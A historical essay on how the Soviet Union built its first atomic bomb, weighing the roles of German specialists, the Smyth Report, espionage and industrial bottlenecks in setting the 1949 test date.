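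Only 14 German specialists worked at Elektrostal, and their final process was only partly German. According to Oleynikov, they learned of a better way to purify uranium from the Russian translation of the Smyth Report and had it ready to run by June 1946. A Soviet scientist proposed a change to how the plant made the metal. Riehl suspected that this idea came from spies, but other accounts trace it to Soviet laboratory work in 1944. A Soviet factory supplied a better furnace. For most of the first year, aircraft brought the plant's pure calcium from a factory at Bitterfeld in Germany.

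Soviet specialists worked out how to produce uranium metal between June and November 1946. Shamberg notes that they proudly compare these six months with the 23 that the Americans needed. The comparison overstates their achievement, because Riehl had already spent years making uranium metal and the Americans had published part of what they had learned. Riehl contributed a great deal, and after the 1949 test he became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour.

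### From the first reactor to the test

In June 1946 the government gave KB-11 its deadlines, which Goncharov and colleagues print in full. The bureau was to make prototypes without nuclear material by 1 September 1947 and have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. The project missed the second deadline by almost twenty months.

| Date | Event | Months after the August 1945 decree |
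|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | Design of the production reactor begins | 7 |
| 25 December 1946 | The experimental reactor starts in Moscow | 16 |
| 10 June 1948 | The production reactor starts in the Urals | 34 |
| January 1949 | Operators shut the production reactor down for repairs | 41 |
| February 1949 | The chemical plant delivers its first plutonium | 42 |
| 26 March 1949 | The production reactor restarts | 43 |
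| Mid-April 1949 | The first plutonium metal | 44 |
| Early August 1949 | The plutonium parts of RDS-1 are ready | 47 |
| 29 August 1949 | The test | 48 |

Engineers used the experimental reactor, which was not meant to make enough plutonium for a bomb, to settle the size and operating characteristics of the production reactor. By 1947 chemists were extracting milligrams of plutonium from the experimental reactor's uranium to work out how a full-sized plant should do it. Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of the First Main Directorate, wrote that the reactor's success gave everyone confidence and that the work went faster afterwards. But Kurchatov had Nikolai Dollezhal, the head of a chemical engineering institute, start designing the production reactor nine months before that success.

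Construction at Combine No. 817 began in 1946. Boris Vannikov, who ran the First Main Directorate, and Kurchatov lived near the site for more than a year while workers installed the reactor and got it running. It reached full power on 22 June 1948. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reports that aluminium linings then corroded, uranium rods swelled, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak, the operators had to stop the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that they shut the reactor down to replace every lining.

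Accounts differ on how long this took. Diakov says about three months, but he also says the reactor was running again on 26 March. Since the operators stopped it in January, those dates allow twelve weeks at most and slightly under eight at least. Shamberg says it restarted at the end of March, so the stoppage must have lasted about eight to twelve weeks.

The stoppage may have delayed the bomb by less time than it lasted, because the chemists still had uranium from the previous year's operation to process for part of it. The chemical plant had begun work only at the end of 1948, and it delivered its first plutonium in February, while the reactor was idle. The first small piece of plutonium metal followed on 14 April according to Shamberg, or 16 April according to Diakov.

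Goncharov and colleagues say that intelligence about the American designs made the short deadlines of 1946 possible. This is plausible for the schedule on paper. But at the deadline of 1 January 1948, the first production reactor was still five months away, so the bomb would have been late even with a finished, perfect design. Soviet planners often set deadlines to put pressure on people, so the missed date is a poor guide to what anyone expected, but it does give an idea of how far the design schedule was ahead of plutonium production.

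The Soviet Union had the Smyth Report and stolen papers, but it took about as long as the United States to get from its first reactor to its first test. The Americans took 31 and a half months, starting in December 1942, and the Soviet Union took 32. The information may still have helped, since the Soviet Union was much poorer and its worse industrial conditions could have cancelled out the time saved.

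### Why a bomb with enriched uranium came only in 1951

The June 1946 plan also called for a uranium bomb by 1 June 1948, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb containing highly enriched uranium until 1951. Shamberg calls that bomb the second Soviet one, but Goncharov and colleagues describe RDS-2, tested that year, as a plutonium design. The uranium was therefore probably first used in a later test.

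The main method of enrichment was gaseous diffusion, in which a plant pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter isotope passes through slightly more easily, so each pass raises its share by a tiny amount. To produce usefully enriched uranium, a plant must connect thousands of machines in sequence and keep them all running. The first stages started up in 1948, but the machines broke down, and so much of the gas decomposed along the way that almost none reached the final stages.

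By July 1943 Kurchatov had read 29 intelligence reports on gaseous diffusion, as many as on graphite reactors, and after the war he also had the Smyth Report. Soviet engineers knew that the method worked and roughly what an American plant looked like, so lack of information was not the obvious cause of their difficulties. They lacked factories that could make the machines for such a plant and people who had run them, and they had to acquire both themselves. Shamberg adds that Britain mastered the technology only in 1956 and France in 1967.

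When Beria came to see what was wrong, he told the engineers that the country had given them everything they had asked for. If they did not finish in three months, he said, they should "prepare rusks", meaning pack for prison. He also called in leading chemists, who helped find remedies, and the plant got new motors and a supply of dry air. It still could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, so its product had to go to another plant, which separated the isotopes with a 6,000-ton electromagnet. That method was too slow and used too much power to do all the enrichment.

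Most of the German specialists were working on enrichment too, partly because of Manfred von Ardenne, a Berlin inventor with his own laboratory. When Beria told him in 1945 to build an atomic bomb, von Ardenne thought that anyone who built one would never see Germany again, and proposed that his institute enrich uranium instead. He and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz each got an institute on the Black Sea. Shamberg counts about 300 German specialists and skilled workers in the whole project by the end of 1948. Oleynikov gives almost that many for von Ardenne's institute alone, perhaps because his count includes prisoners of war.

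It is not clear how much the Germans achieved. In Shamberg's account, Kikoin invited some of them to the failing diffusion plant, where they were astonished by its scale and had nothing to suggest. Oleynikov credits them with filters for the plant and an instrument used there to measure how far the isotopes had separated. Both accounts may be right, since the Germans could have supplied useful parts without knowing how to fix the plant. Their work for the plant did not affect the date of the first test, because RDS-1 used plutonium.

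Other German groups did even less to speed up the bomb. Max Volmer, a physical chemist, designed a plant to make heavy water, an alternative to graphite in reactors, but the plant proved inefficient and the first bomb did not need heavy water. Heinz Pose's group studied types of reactor that the project used only later, if at all. None of the Germans worked on the bomb's design. Riehl may be the one German who did speed up the project, largely because everyone else was waiting for his uranium metal.

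### What lay on the critical path

For the first sixteen months after the decree, the supply of uranium limited how soon the experimental reactor could start, and more or better physicists would hardly have sped this up. The Moscow Electrode Plant had begun producing graphite for the reactor by August 1945, and the German uranium oxide reached the Soviet Union by the end of that year. The plant at Elektrostal took until November 1946 to turn enough of the oxide into metal, and Kurchatov started the reactor the next month.

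Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the discovery of the German oxide had saved a year, but there are two versions of the remark. In Oleynikov's, it saved the whole project a year. In the version Holloway gave the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it saved a year in building the experimental reactor. A year's delay to that reactor would not necessarily have delayed the bomb by a year.

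Judging roughly from the mining figures, a year's delay to the experimental reactor is believable, if perhaps a little high. Eastern European mines supplied about 60 tons of uranium in 1946, so the 46 tons for the reactor would not have been mined until towards the end of the year. Making it into metal might then have taken another six months or more, so the reactor could have started in the middle of 1947 at the earliest.

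Without the German oxide, the production reactor would have been delayed less than the experimental one. By the end of 1947 the mines had supplied at least 335 tons of uranium, more than the 196 tons the two reactors needed together, and the production reactor did not start until June 1948. With luck, mined uranium could have filled it close to the actual date. But this calculation leaves out losses in processing, and a delay to the experimental reactor would have held up the engineers and chemists who relied on it. The German oxide probably brought the bomb forward by between a few months and a year.

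By 1948 ore was probably no longer the main constraint. The project still had to finish a reactor and a chemical plant in the Urals and learn to operate them. The crash programme mattered most here, since a project on the scale of May 1945 could not have built these plants, known as Combine No. 817. The plutonium parts were ready less than four weeks before the test, which strongly suggests that plutonium was the final constraint on the test date.

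Information could do little for several tasks on this path, such as supplying ore and housing 45,000 builders. American engineers had run large reactors since 1944, yet Soviet operators still learned about corrosion and leaks from experience. This looks like tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from documents, though the operators may also have lacked good enough materials.

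But information did matter in two places. The purification method from the Smyth Report reached Elektrostal just when the supply of uranium metal was delaying the whole project, so any time it saved probably made the first test earlier. The choice of route to the bomb mattered more. If Soviet physicists had still thought in 1945, as they had in 1940, that a reactor needed enriched uranium, they would have had to wait for an enrichment plant. The first stages of one started up only in 1948, and the machines broke down, whereas the experimental reactor was running on natural uranium in December 1946. Whatever turned Kurchatov towards plutonium and graphite may have saved more time than any improvement to the reactor itself.

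KB-11 had from June 1946 until early August 1949 to produce a working bomb design, because there was not enough finished plutonium for a bomb before then. The stolen design brought the test forward only if Soviet physicists would have needed longer than that on their own. If they would have needed until 1951, it saved about two years.

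## The Smyth Report as a published guide

The U.S. War Department released an official history of the Manhattan Project for the newspapers of 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton, wrote it, and people soon called it the Smyth Report because its formal title was cumbersome. A government printing cost thirty-five cents.

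The report's effect is separate from the Demonstration's, because the Americans could have bombed Hiroshima without publishing the report. The question is how much a description of the leader's path helps a Follower that already knows the path leads to a bomb.

### Why the Americans published it

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalls discussing a public account with senior colleagues in the autumn of 1943. General Groves commissioned it the following spring. Smyth wrote it in a Princeton office with bars on the windows and an armed guard next door, without knowing whether it would be published.

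He found it curious that the idea appealed both to people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible and to those who wanted to tell it as little as possible. Smyth himself wanted an informed public. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he says he was writing for scientists and engineers who could then explain the bomb to their fellow citizens. Michael Krepon's *The Smyth Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes a passage near the end in which Smyth argues that in a free country the people should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives.

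Groves wanted a line between what was open and what was secret. Tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, and journalists would question them. If the government published one authorised account, former employees could discuss anything in it. Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who revealed more risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, still defends the report on these grounds. Appearances probably mattered too. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, notes that the project's officials cared a good deal about how their own history would affect public opinion of the bomb.

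The British had to agree to publication, and James Chadwick, who led their scientists in America, at first could not see why anyone would want to publish the report. Reading the manuscript alarmed him further. Groves and the scientific administrator James Conant persuaded him that a report might be needed to protect "the really essential facts". Truman approved the release on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing.

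### The rules for what went in

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, used written criteria to decide what the report could include. An item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be harmless. An item counted as harmless if competent scientists already knew it, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a group of fifteen, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

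The most revealing criterion for release allowed anything that competent scientists could guess from existing knowledge "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful". Smyth and Tolman assumed that good physicists could deduce such information once they knew the bomb worked, so they saw no point in withholding it.

The one-year rule limits what a rival can gain from a single item, but not from the whole book. Suppose the report contained ten items that would each have taken fifteen people a year to discover. A country with 150 available scientists could find all ten in a year, while a country with fifteen would need ten years. Kurchatov's laboratory had 25 scientists in April 1944. So even by this standard, the report could have saved a small project more than a year of research, though its bomb would not necessarily have been ready a year earlier. The rule also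 assumes that the fifteen scientists know what to look for, which the critics thought the report gave away.

In April 1945 Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, how Groves wanted the rules applied. The nuclear physics could stay, but all discussion of how to build the weapon itself had to go, apart from a general statement of the problem. Groves also wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, reasoning that an ordinary scientist could do little of that work without supplies he would not have. This may have been a sensible way to judge what American readers needed, but it was a poor guide to what would help a government that could provide the supplies.

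### What the report contained and left out

Smyth began with the physics, then alternated between administrative history and technical progress. He devoted one chapter to the reactor work at Chicago in 1942 and another to the problem of producing plutonium as it stood in February 1943. Readers could therefore follow the order in which the Americans had met their problems and see the answers. They learned that both enriched uranium and plutonium were practical, roughly how each method of making them worked, and how enormous the plants had to be.

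The report's most important omission was implosion. A Follower with only the report could plan reactors and a chemical plant, but would end up with plutonium and no bomb design that could use it. Smyth also gives the nature of the barriers in the American gaseous diffusion plant as an example of an undisclosed secret. The Soviet project had to develop its own barrier, and in 1947 it was still offering its prize for one that was good enough. Groves was right here that a detail could be worth protecting even after the general method was public.

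Outsiders thought about implosion even though the report left it out. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. According to a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly from the child of one member, they submitted the book in 1946, security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they were persuaded to drop their discussion of implosion. This is a family recollection, and the group could have picked up the idea from gossip. Still, it suggests that good physicists with no access to secrets could arrive at the basic idea of implosion, though that is far from designing a bomb that uses it.

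The Smyth Report dealt mainly with fissile material, while the design of the plutonium bomb stayed secret. The published part was relevant to the Soviet timetable because the first test had to wait for plutonium. But its value there was limited, since much of the delay came from engineering that Smyth had left out or that nobody could learn from a book.

### The case against publishing

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pressed hardest for secrecy before the war, thought the Smyth Report gave away too much. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), quotes his complaint that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called its publication a serious breach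 of security. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952 that the report had even given the locations of the plants.

Gordin explains the quarrel as a disagreement about which kind of knowledge helps a rival. Groves worried about advanced technical details and thought the general picture would come out in the newspapers anyway. His critics thought the general picture would save a rival the most time, because anyone who started with the right approach could work out the details. Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" for the late 1940s. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French veteran of atomic research, agreed with them that nothing matters more in a broad research programme than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought publication was wise on balance, since total silence would have led to leaks.

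Knowing which approaches work saves a Follower the most when it can drop the others. The Soviet project illustrates this less well than one might expect, because Kurchatov's plans already covered graphite reactors, heavy water and enrichment before the report came out, and the Soviet Union went on to pursue all of them. By Ord's figures, the Americans had spent about a quarter of their budget on each of the two main enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Both had worked, so the report gave Moscow no reason to abandon either.

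Following the Smyth Report could also mean repeating American mistakes. The wartime project had given up on separating isotopes with centrifuges. According to Ord, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work after the war with fairly minor innovations, and the machines were about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. A country in a hurry would still have had good reason to copy what had already worked.

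### The Russian edition and its readers

Soviet translators had the Russian text typeset by mid-November 1945, and the book came out on 30 January 1946. The bibliographic catalogue Lingua Hiroshima lists the publisher as the state press for railway transport. The print run was about 30,000, whereas the entire Soviet bomb effort had employed perhaps a thousand people a year earlier. The book was therefore probably intended for both a far larger workforce and general readers.

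Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn writes in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had the Smyth Report for two nights in a labour camp in 1946. Soon afterwards, in Moscow's Butyrka prison, his fellow prisoner Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a leading expert on the biological effects of radiation, invited him to lecture to the cell's scientific society. Solzhenitsyn explained the atomic bomb with a stub of pencil and an empty cigarette packet, and Timofeev-Ressovsky filled in what he had forgotten. Historians treat *The Gulag Archipelago* with some caution, but the Smyth Report's large print run makes this story easier to believe.

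The Soviet government also used the report as an excuse. When Canada revealed in early 1946 that some Canadians had been giving atomic secrets to the Soviet military attaché, Moscow replied, according to *Time*, that the information was in published works anyway, including those of "the American Smyth". Since Moscow had just been caught spying, this reply is poor evidence of how useful Soviet experts found the report.

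Officials distributed the translation widely among the project's scientists and engineers. David Holloway's research shows that these readers consulted it several times to see how the Americans had dealt with a problem they had also run into. At Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site, the employee welfare organisation sold 8,000 copies of the report. Many of the buyers had presumably spent the war on one small task without knowing its purpose, and a Soviet engineer new to the project would have been in much the same position.

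### The deleted sentence

Some atoms produced by fission absorb neutrons, which makes a chain reaction harder to sustain. Physicists call this poisoning. In the August 1945 printing, Smyth wrote that an unforeseen poisoning effect had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating. Groves had considered this a borderline secret, and he had the sentence removed before Princeton University Press published its edition in September. The rest of the paragraph, which explained poisoning in general terms, stayed in.

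The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, yet their text includes the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the Russian edition in 1948, concluded that at least one technically trained person had "screened the Smyth Report in great detail" and that the secret was certainly out. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, writes that the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that poisoning was important.

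The story fits a remark by Gordin, quoted in a Shepherd Express review, that learning what you are not supposed to know can be as valuable as the secret itself, but the Russian translators may not have noticed that anyone had tried to suppress the sentence. A reader who later compared several printings found it in the British official edition of 1945, which Lingua Hiroshima also lists, and in a 1947 reprint by the U.S. Government Printing Office. The reprint came too late for the translators, but they could have taken the sentence from the British edition if it appeared in time.

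The dates suggest another innocent explanation. The Princeton edition reached bookshops on 10 September, and the Russian text was typeset about two months later. Hurried translators may well have started with the August printing and switched to the Princeton edition when it arrived. The sentence would then have survived because they had already translated it. Kramish had other signs that the Soviets used more than one edition, and he was probably right. But there is no proof that they noticed this deletion or learned anything from it.

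The deletion could not have kept the secret, because the War Department had already given about a thousand copies of the first printing to the press. In 1962, Smyth still listed the Hanford problem among the undisclosed secrets. He was right in a narrow sense, because the sentence did not identify xenon as the cause, but it did warn readers of a serious and unexpected problem. The warning may have spared Soviet engineers a surprise, but it did not help them with the corrosion and leaks that later shut down their production reactor.

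### How useful it was, and to whom

Ord believes the Smyth Report would have greatly helped many other countries' programmes but was of relatively little use to the Soviet Union, because Soviet spies had already supplied much of what was in it. He argues that it mainly confirmed the Soviets' espionage reports, which were sometimes unreliable. Gordin values it more highly, describing it as a general guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the "thousands upon thousands" of engineers and workers drafted into the project.

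These judgements are compatible, because Ord is describing what the Soviet state knew and Gordin what its employees could read. According to Schweber and colleagues, only Beria and Kurchatov had access to all the intelligence, and they tightly controlled its circulation, though Yakov Terletsky, the physicist who questioned Bohr in Copenhagen, described procedures that limited what even Kurchatov saw. A chemist at a uranium plant could consult the Smyth Report at work even though he wasn't allowed to know that the stolen documents existed.

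The Smyth Report could give Beria and Kurchatov much more confidence in what their spies had told them. Suppose, for illustration, that Beria thought a spy's report had a 70 per cent chance of being genuine, and that a genuine report would agree with Smyth nine times in ten but a planted one only one time in ten. Once he found that they agreed, he should have raised the chance to about 95 per cent. The calculation fails if the Americans had planted the same falsehoods in both places. The Smyth Report also could not confirm spies' reports on subjects it left out, such as implosion, so those needed checking in some other way.

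The best evidence that the Smyth Report helped people without access to the spies' reports is the purification method that Riehl's group at Elektrostal took from the Russian translation. The dates fit, since the group had the method ready to run within about five months of the book's publication. Beria was unlikely to show his spies' reports to a group of Germans, so even if Moscow already had the method in a stolen document, the published version was probably the one that reached them. The example also suggests that Groves was too confident in his rules, because purification was practical chemistry, the kind of material he had meant to cut back.

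Smyth doubted that anyone could estimate how much other countries owed to American publications or to spies. He thought that neither had mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty that a bomb could work. As evidence, he cited the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States had released no official information about it. But Smyth was defending his own report, and the comparison is loose, because by then the Soviet Union had trained staff, working reactors and experience of building one kind of bomb, all of which it lacked in 1945. The historian Barton Bernstein, writing in the symposium on Gordin's book, also thinks it unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much of the Soviet project's history is still secret.

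Without the Smyth Report, Kurchatov's physicists could have written a sound primer of their own, but they would have had to stop other work to do it. If they had drawn on stolen papers, Beria would have had to let thousands of people read material he had kept from almost everyone, or wait while somebody disguised its source. Doing without the report might have delayed training by some months, but it would not necessarily have delayed the first test, because many of the engineers who needed the primer were also waiting for uranium.

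## Espionage and the choice of route, 1941 to 1945

By the time the Smyth Report came out, Kurchatov had been reading secret British and American papers for nearly three years. He had little money to build anything before Hiroshima, so the papers mainly affected his plans, above all whether he would enrich uranium or make plutonium in a reactor. The historian Richard Rhodes has argued that learning of plutonium in March 1943, instead of August 1945, saved the Soviet Union about two years.

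### The MAUD report in Moscow

In July 1941 a committee of six British physicists concluded in the MAUD report that a bomb of highly enriched uranium was possible and might take two or three years to make. Anatoly Gorsky, who ran Soviet intelligence from the London embassy, sent the report to Moscow that October.

His source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five", a ring of well-placed British spies. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who helped oversee the British work. In 1993 he denied passing on the information, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an official U.S. Department of Energy history. Donald Maclean, another of the five, reported a possible bomb to Moscow at about the same time.

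The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report for about a year. Holloway gives two reasons in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that was three years away could not help stop it. Beria also suspected disinformation because the material from the Cambridge Five was so good.

Vladimir Barkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in wartime London, helped obtain the report. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, describe his talk at a conference of Soviet project veterans, where he called Beria "suspicious and ignorant". Kovalchuk and colleagues, however, write that Beria treated the intelligence with the utmost care. In the autumn of 1942, Beria used a report by his intelligence chief to brief Stalin on foreign work and on what the Soviet Union could do. The two accounts may describe different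 dates, since Beria had much more evidence by late 1942 than he had a year earlier.

The American response to the same report suggests that Beria's distrust explains less than it seems to. Britain openly gave the United States a copy, and Ord describes how Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Briggs had no reason to suspect a trap, and his country was not yet at war. The Americans took the report seriously only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded. He explained the results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and they both argued the case in Washington. Nobody could do the same in Moscow, because the Soviets had stolen the report and could not question the scientists who wrote it.

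Stalin eventually signed the directive of September 1942 after further intelligence arrived by another route, this time about German work. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the secret reports with overturning the assumption that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The lost year probably made little difference, since the invasion had stopped most nuclear research.

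### What Kurchatov learned

Officials consulted several scientists in 1942 without telling them about the intelligence. Molotov recalled that Kapitsa told him the bomb was a matter for the future and not a weapon for this war. Kurchatov first saw the secret papers that October or November, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. According to Holloway, Kurchatov judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had written the report.

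On 27 November 1942 Kurchatov sent Molotov his analysis, with proposals for organising the work. He wanted a special committee under the State Defense Committee, with Molotov as chairman and Ioffe, Kapitsa and Semyonov among its members. Stalin did not create a similar body until August 1945. The intelligence had persuaded Kurchatov that the work needed backing from the top, but he could not get it.

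In March 1943 Kurchatov handwrote two long letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier who monitored the project day to day. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons designer, quote them in an essay that Libmonster has reposted in part. In the first letter, dated 7 March, Kurchatov compared the intelligence with Soviet results and found that some of it was not new. For example, Flerov had already suggested the principle of the gun-type bomb, and Kurchatov's own laboratory had measured about the same number of neutrons per fission as French and American researchers. He was glad to learn that Otto Frisch in Britain had confirmed Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery of spontaneous fission.

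He was also sceptical, calling some of the conclusions dubious and others poorly substantiated. He was surprised that Western physicists preferred gaseous diffusion to centrifuges for separating isotopes. His surprise looks reasonable now, given how well centrifuges worked after the war.

The second letter, dated 22 March, was about plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed "fragmentary remarks" in the intelligence that a reactor might make use of uranium-238, and that its products might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He followed these up in the *Physical Review*, an American journal, which had published articles on elements heavier than uranium in the summer of 1940. From the hints and the articles he reasoned as follows:

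1. A uranium reactor would produce a new element, which he called eka-osmium and which is now called plutonium.
2. According to current theory, a neutron striking its nucleus should release energy and more neutrons, so it could sustain a chain reaction.
3. It could be extracted from the reactor and used in a bomb, so nobody would need to separate the isotopes of uranium.

Kurchatov called the prospects "captivating". He had identified them partly through espionage and partly through a journal that had been public for almost three years.

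According to Reed and Kramish, one speaker at the conference said that detailed intelligence on plutonium arrived on 22 March 1943, and another said June. Kurchatov mentions only fragments in his own letter of 22 March, so the details probably came later. He still needed to know how plutonium behaved, and no Soviet laboratory had any to measure. Holloway says that the key measurements arrived only after Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in 1944.

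The plutonium route also required a reactor that could run on natural uranium. In 1940 Kurchatov had thought that such a reactor might work with heavy water as the moderator, but that ordinary water or carbon would require enriched uranium. His first plans for Laboratory No. 2, in 1943, assigned teams to natural-uranium reactors with three different moderators: ordinary water, graphite and heavy water. The first could not have worked, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. The stolen papers had evidently encouraged him to reconsider natural uranium without showing him exactly which design to use.

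They also had not told him that such a reactor already existed. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, using graphite and natural uranium. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow* quotes a memo of 3 July 1943 in which Kurchatov wrote that the Americans might succeed "in the near future". So for at least the first few months, he pursued natural-uranium reactors without knowing that anyone had made one work.

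### Guiding colleagues without naming the source

Kurchatov had to use the intelligence he read without revealing its source. Many of his colleagues believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a great reputation for scientific intuition. Holloway says it was awkward when the history became public around the end of the Soviet period, because physicists who thought they had solved problems themselves learned that Kurchatov, and sometimes Khariton, had already known the answers.

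The secrecy was not complete. The New York Review of Books says Kurchatov was forbidden to share the British reports with other scientists, but *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says he could show documents to his deputies if Pervukhin authorised it. It names Khariton, Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich, who worked on isotope separation, among the scientists who were well informed about Western progress. The ban may have been loosened later, when Kurchatov needed specialists to judge the material.

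This arrangement limited how much time a stolen result could save. Kurchatov could save a team all the time it would have spent on a method he knew would fail, but a team he pointed to a working method still had to do the calculations and experiments itself. Repeating the work had some value as a check, since Kurchatov could not be sure the papers were genuine or correct. Kovalchuk and colleagues say the intelligence saved the project from some mistakes but would have been useless without this work.

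Spies and physicists later quarrelled over the credit. In *Soviet scientists speak out*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Khariton and Smirnov cite Soviet nuclear physics before 1941 to answer a KGB claim that espionage had produced the bomb. Both sides had reputations to defend, but Barkovsky, a career intelligence officer, said at the conference that it had debunked the idea that espionage played the most important role. He may have been polite to an audience full of physicists, but he was also giving up credit for his own service.

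### Reactors, enrichment and thousands of pages

For the first few years the best sources were British. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the American historian calls 1941 to 1943 "barren years" for the KGB in the United States (he uses the later name for the civilian intelligence service). Moscow sent its New York officers a list of leading American scientists to approach, but the officers failed to make contact with any of them.

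Fuchs offered his services in Britain in late 1941, according to OSTI, although Haynes puts his recruitment in 1943. He passed on British atomic research and, after moving to New York at the end of 1943, information about the American work on gaseous diffusion. OSTI also lists several sources known only by codename. ERIC, an Englishman, supplied details of atomic research in 1943. QUANTUM, an American source, provided secrets about gaseous diffusion that summer. MAR, a physicist, moved to the plutonium site at Hanford in October.

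QUANTUM, whose identity OSTI treats as a mystery, was probably Boris Podolsky, a Russian-born theorist who had written a famous paper with Einstein. Haynes says Podolsky went to the Soviet embassy in 1943 with a memorandum on gaseous diffusion, wanting a leading scientific post in the Soviet Union. Nothing came of it, because the KGB officers thought their country had enough theorists and wanted someone inside the Manhattan Project who knew how to turn theory into a working bomb.

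Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers spying for Moscow, urged Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, to get a job at Kellex, the company designing the huge K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Kellex hired McNutt in New York, and both the company and the KGB wanted him to move to the site. He refused because he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and did not want to bring up his children at Oak Ridge. He visited the site several times but otherwise stayed in the design office.

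Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on the heavy-water reactor project in Canada. He visited the Chicago reactor laboratory several times in 1944, and in February 1945 he told Soviet intelligence what he had learned. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet officers tried to identify him so that they could recruit him, but failed.

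The Soviet project received a large amount of intelligence for the few people who read it. By mid-1943 Kurchatov was praising 237 intelligence documents on plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1944 he studied 3,000 pages in a month, or about 100 a day, while also running a laboratory, and he called this study only preliminary. The whole operation is often said to have produced about 10,000 pages, but the 3,000 figure is more reliable because Kurchatov gave it in a letter at the time.

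The number of pages of intelligence is a poor measure of the time it saved, because much of the material was about enrichment, which the first bomb did not need. Kurchatov had read a lot of intelligence on diffusion, but in the same 1944 letter he told Beria that isotope separation and raw materials were in particularly bad shape.

Material from Chicago and Hanford was more relevant to the first test. But Barkovsky said that although Soviet intelligence had connections at Hanford and Oak Ridge, it was almost impossible to steal the details of how to process reactor fuel or work the metals. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at Combine No. 817, the Soviet plutonium site, told the conference that when the chemical process went into use, it purified the plutonium more than a thousand times less well than its designers had predicted. She and her colleagues had to redevelop it from scratch with university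 laboratory equipment.

### Did early knowledge of plutonium save two years?

Rhodes reasons that the Soviet Union would have learned about plutonium from the Smyth Report anyway, so espionage mattered only between Kurchatov's letter of March 1943 and the report's publication in August 1945, almost 29 months. His estimate of about two years assumes that learning about plutonium that much earlier brought the bomb forward by nearly as much. This would be plausible if the Soviet Union had spent those months building a plutonium industry, but it had no means to do so.

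Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, one gram of radium and 30,000 roubles. In a February 1943 report on progress since Stalin's directive, officials said that the isotope separation installation he had wanted by 1 January existed only as a draft (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc*, 1943). In April, Kurchatov had to ask Pervukhin to help get a single scientist, Veniamin Kelman, released from the army (Kurchatov, *On the Necessity of Demobilizing V.M. Kelman*, 1943). The army kept Kelman until December 1945.

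Uranium was even harder to get. In July 1943 Kurchatov asked the government to accumulate 100 tons of it in 1944 and 1945, but Reed and Kramish estimate that the stock in 1945 was about five tons. In April 1944 the State Defense Committee ordered 500 kilograms of uranium metal by the end of the year, but the first small ingot appeared only late that year.

The wartime laboratory could do little with its early start. By a rough calculation, 75 staff working for all 29 months would have put in about 180 person-years. A thousand people could do the same amount of work in a little over two months, and after August 1945 the government could supply thousands. Research does not divide up so neatly, and some experiments take just as long however many people work on them, but the calculation suggests that a crash programme could have made up much of the lost time.

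Some of the early work would have been hard to hurry. Laboratory No. 2 started its cyclotron in September 1944 and used it to make traces of plutonium. Kurchatov's brother Boris studied these and drew up the first recommendations for separating plutonium on an industrial scale. The laboratory also needed very pure graphite. The State Defense Committee ordered tens of tons of high-quality blocks in April 1944, and the Moscow Electrode Plant was producing graphite for the reactor by August 1945.

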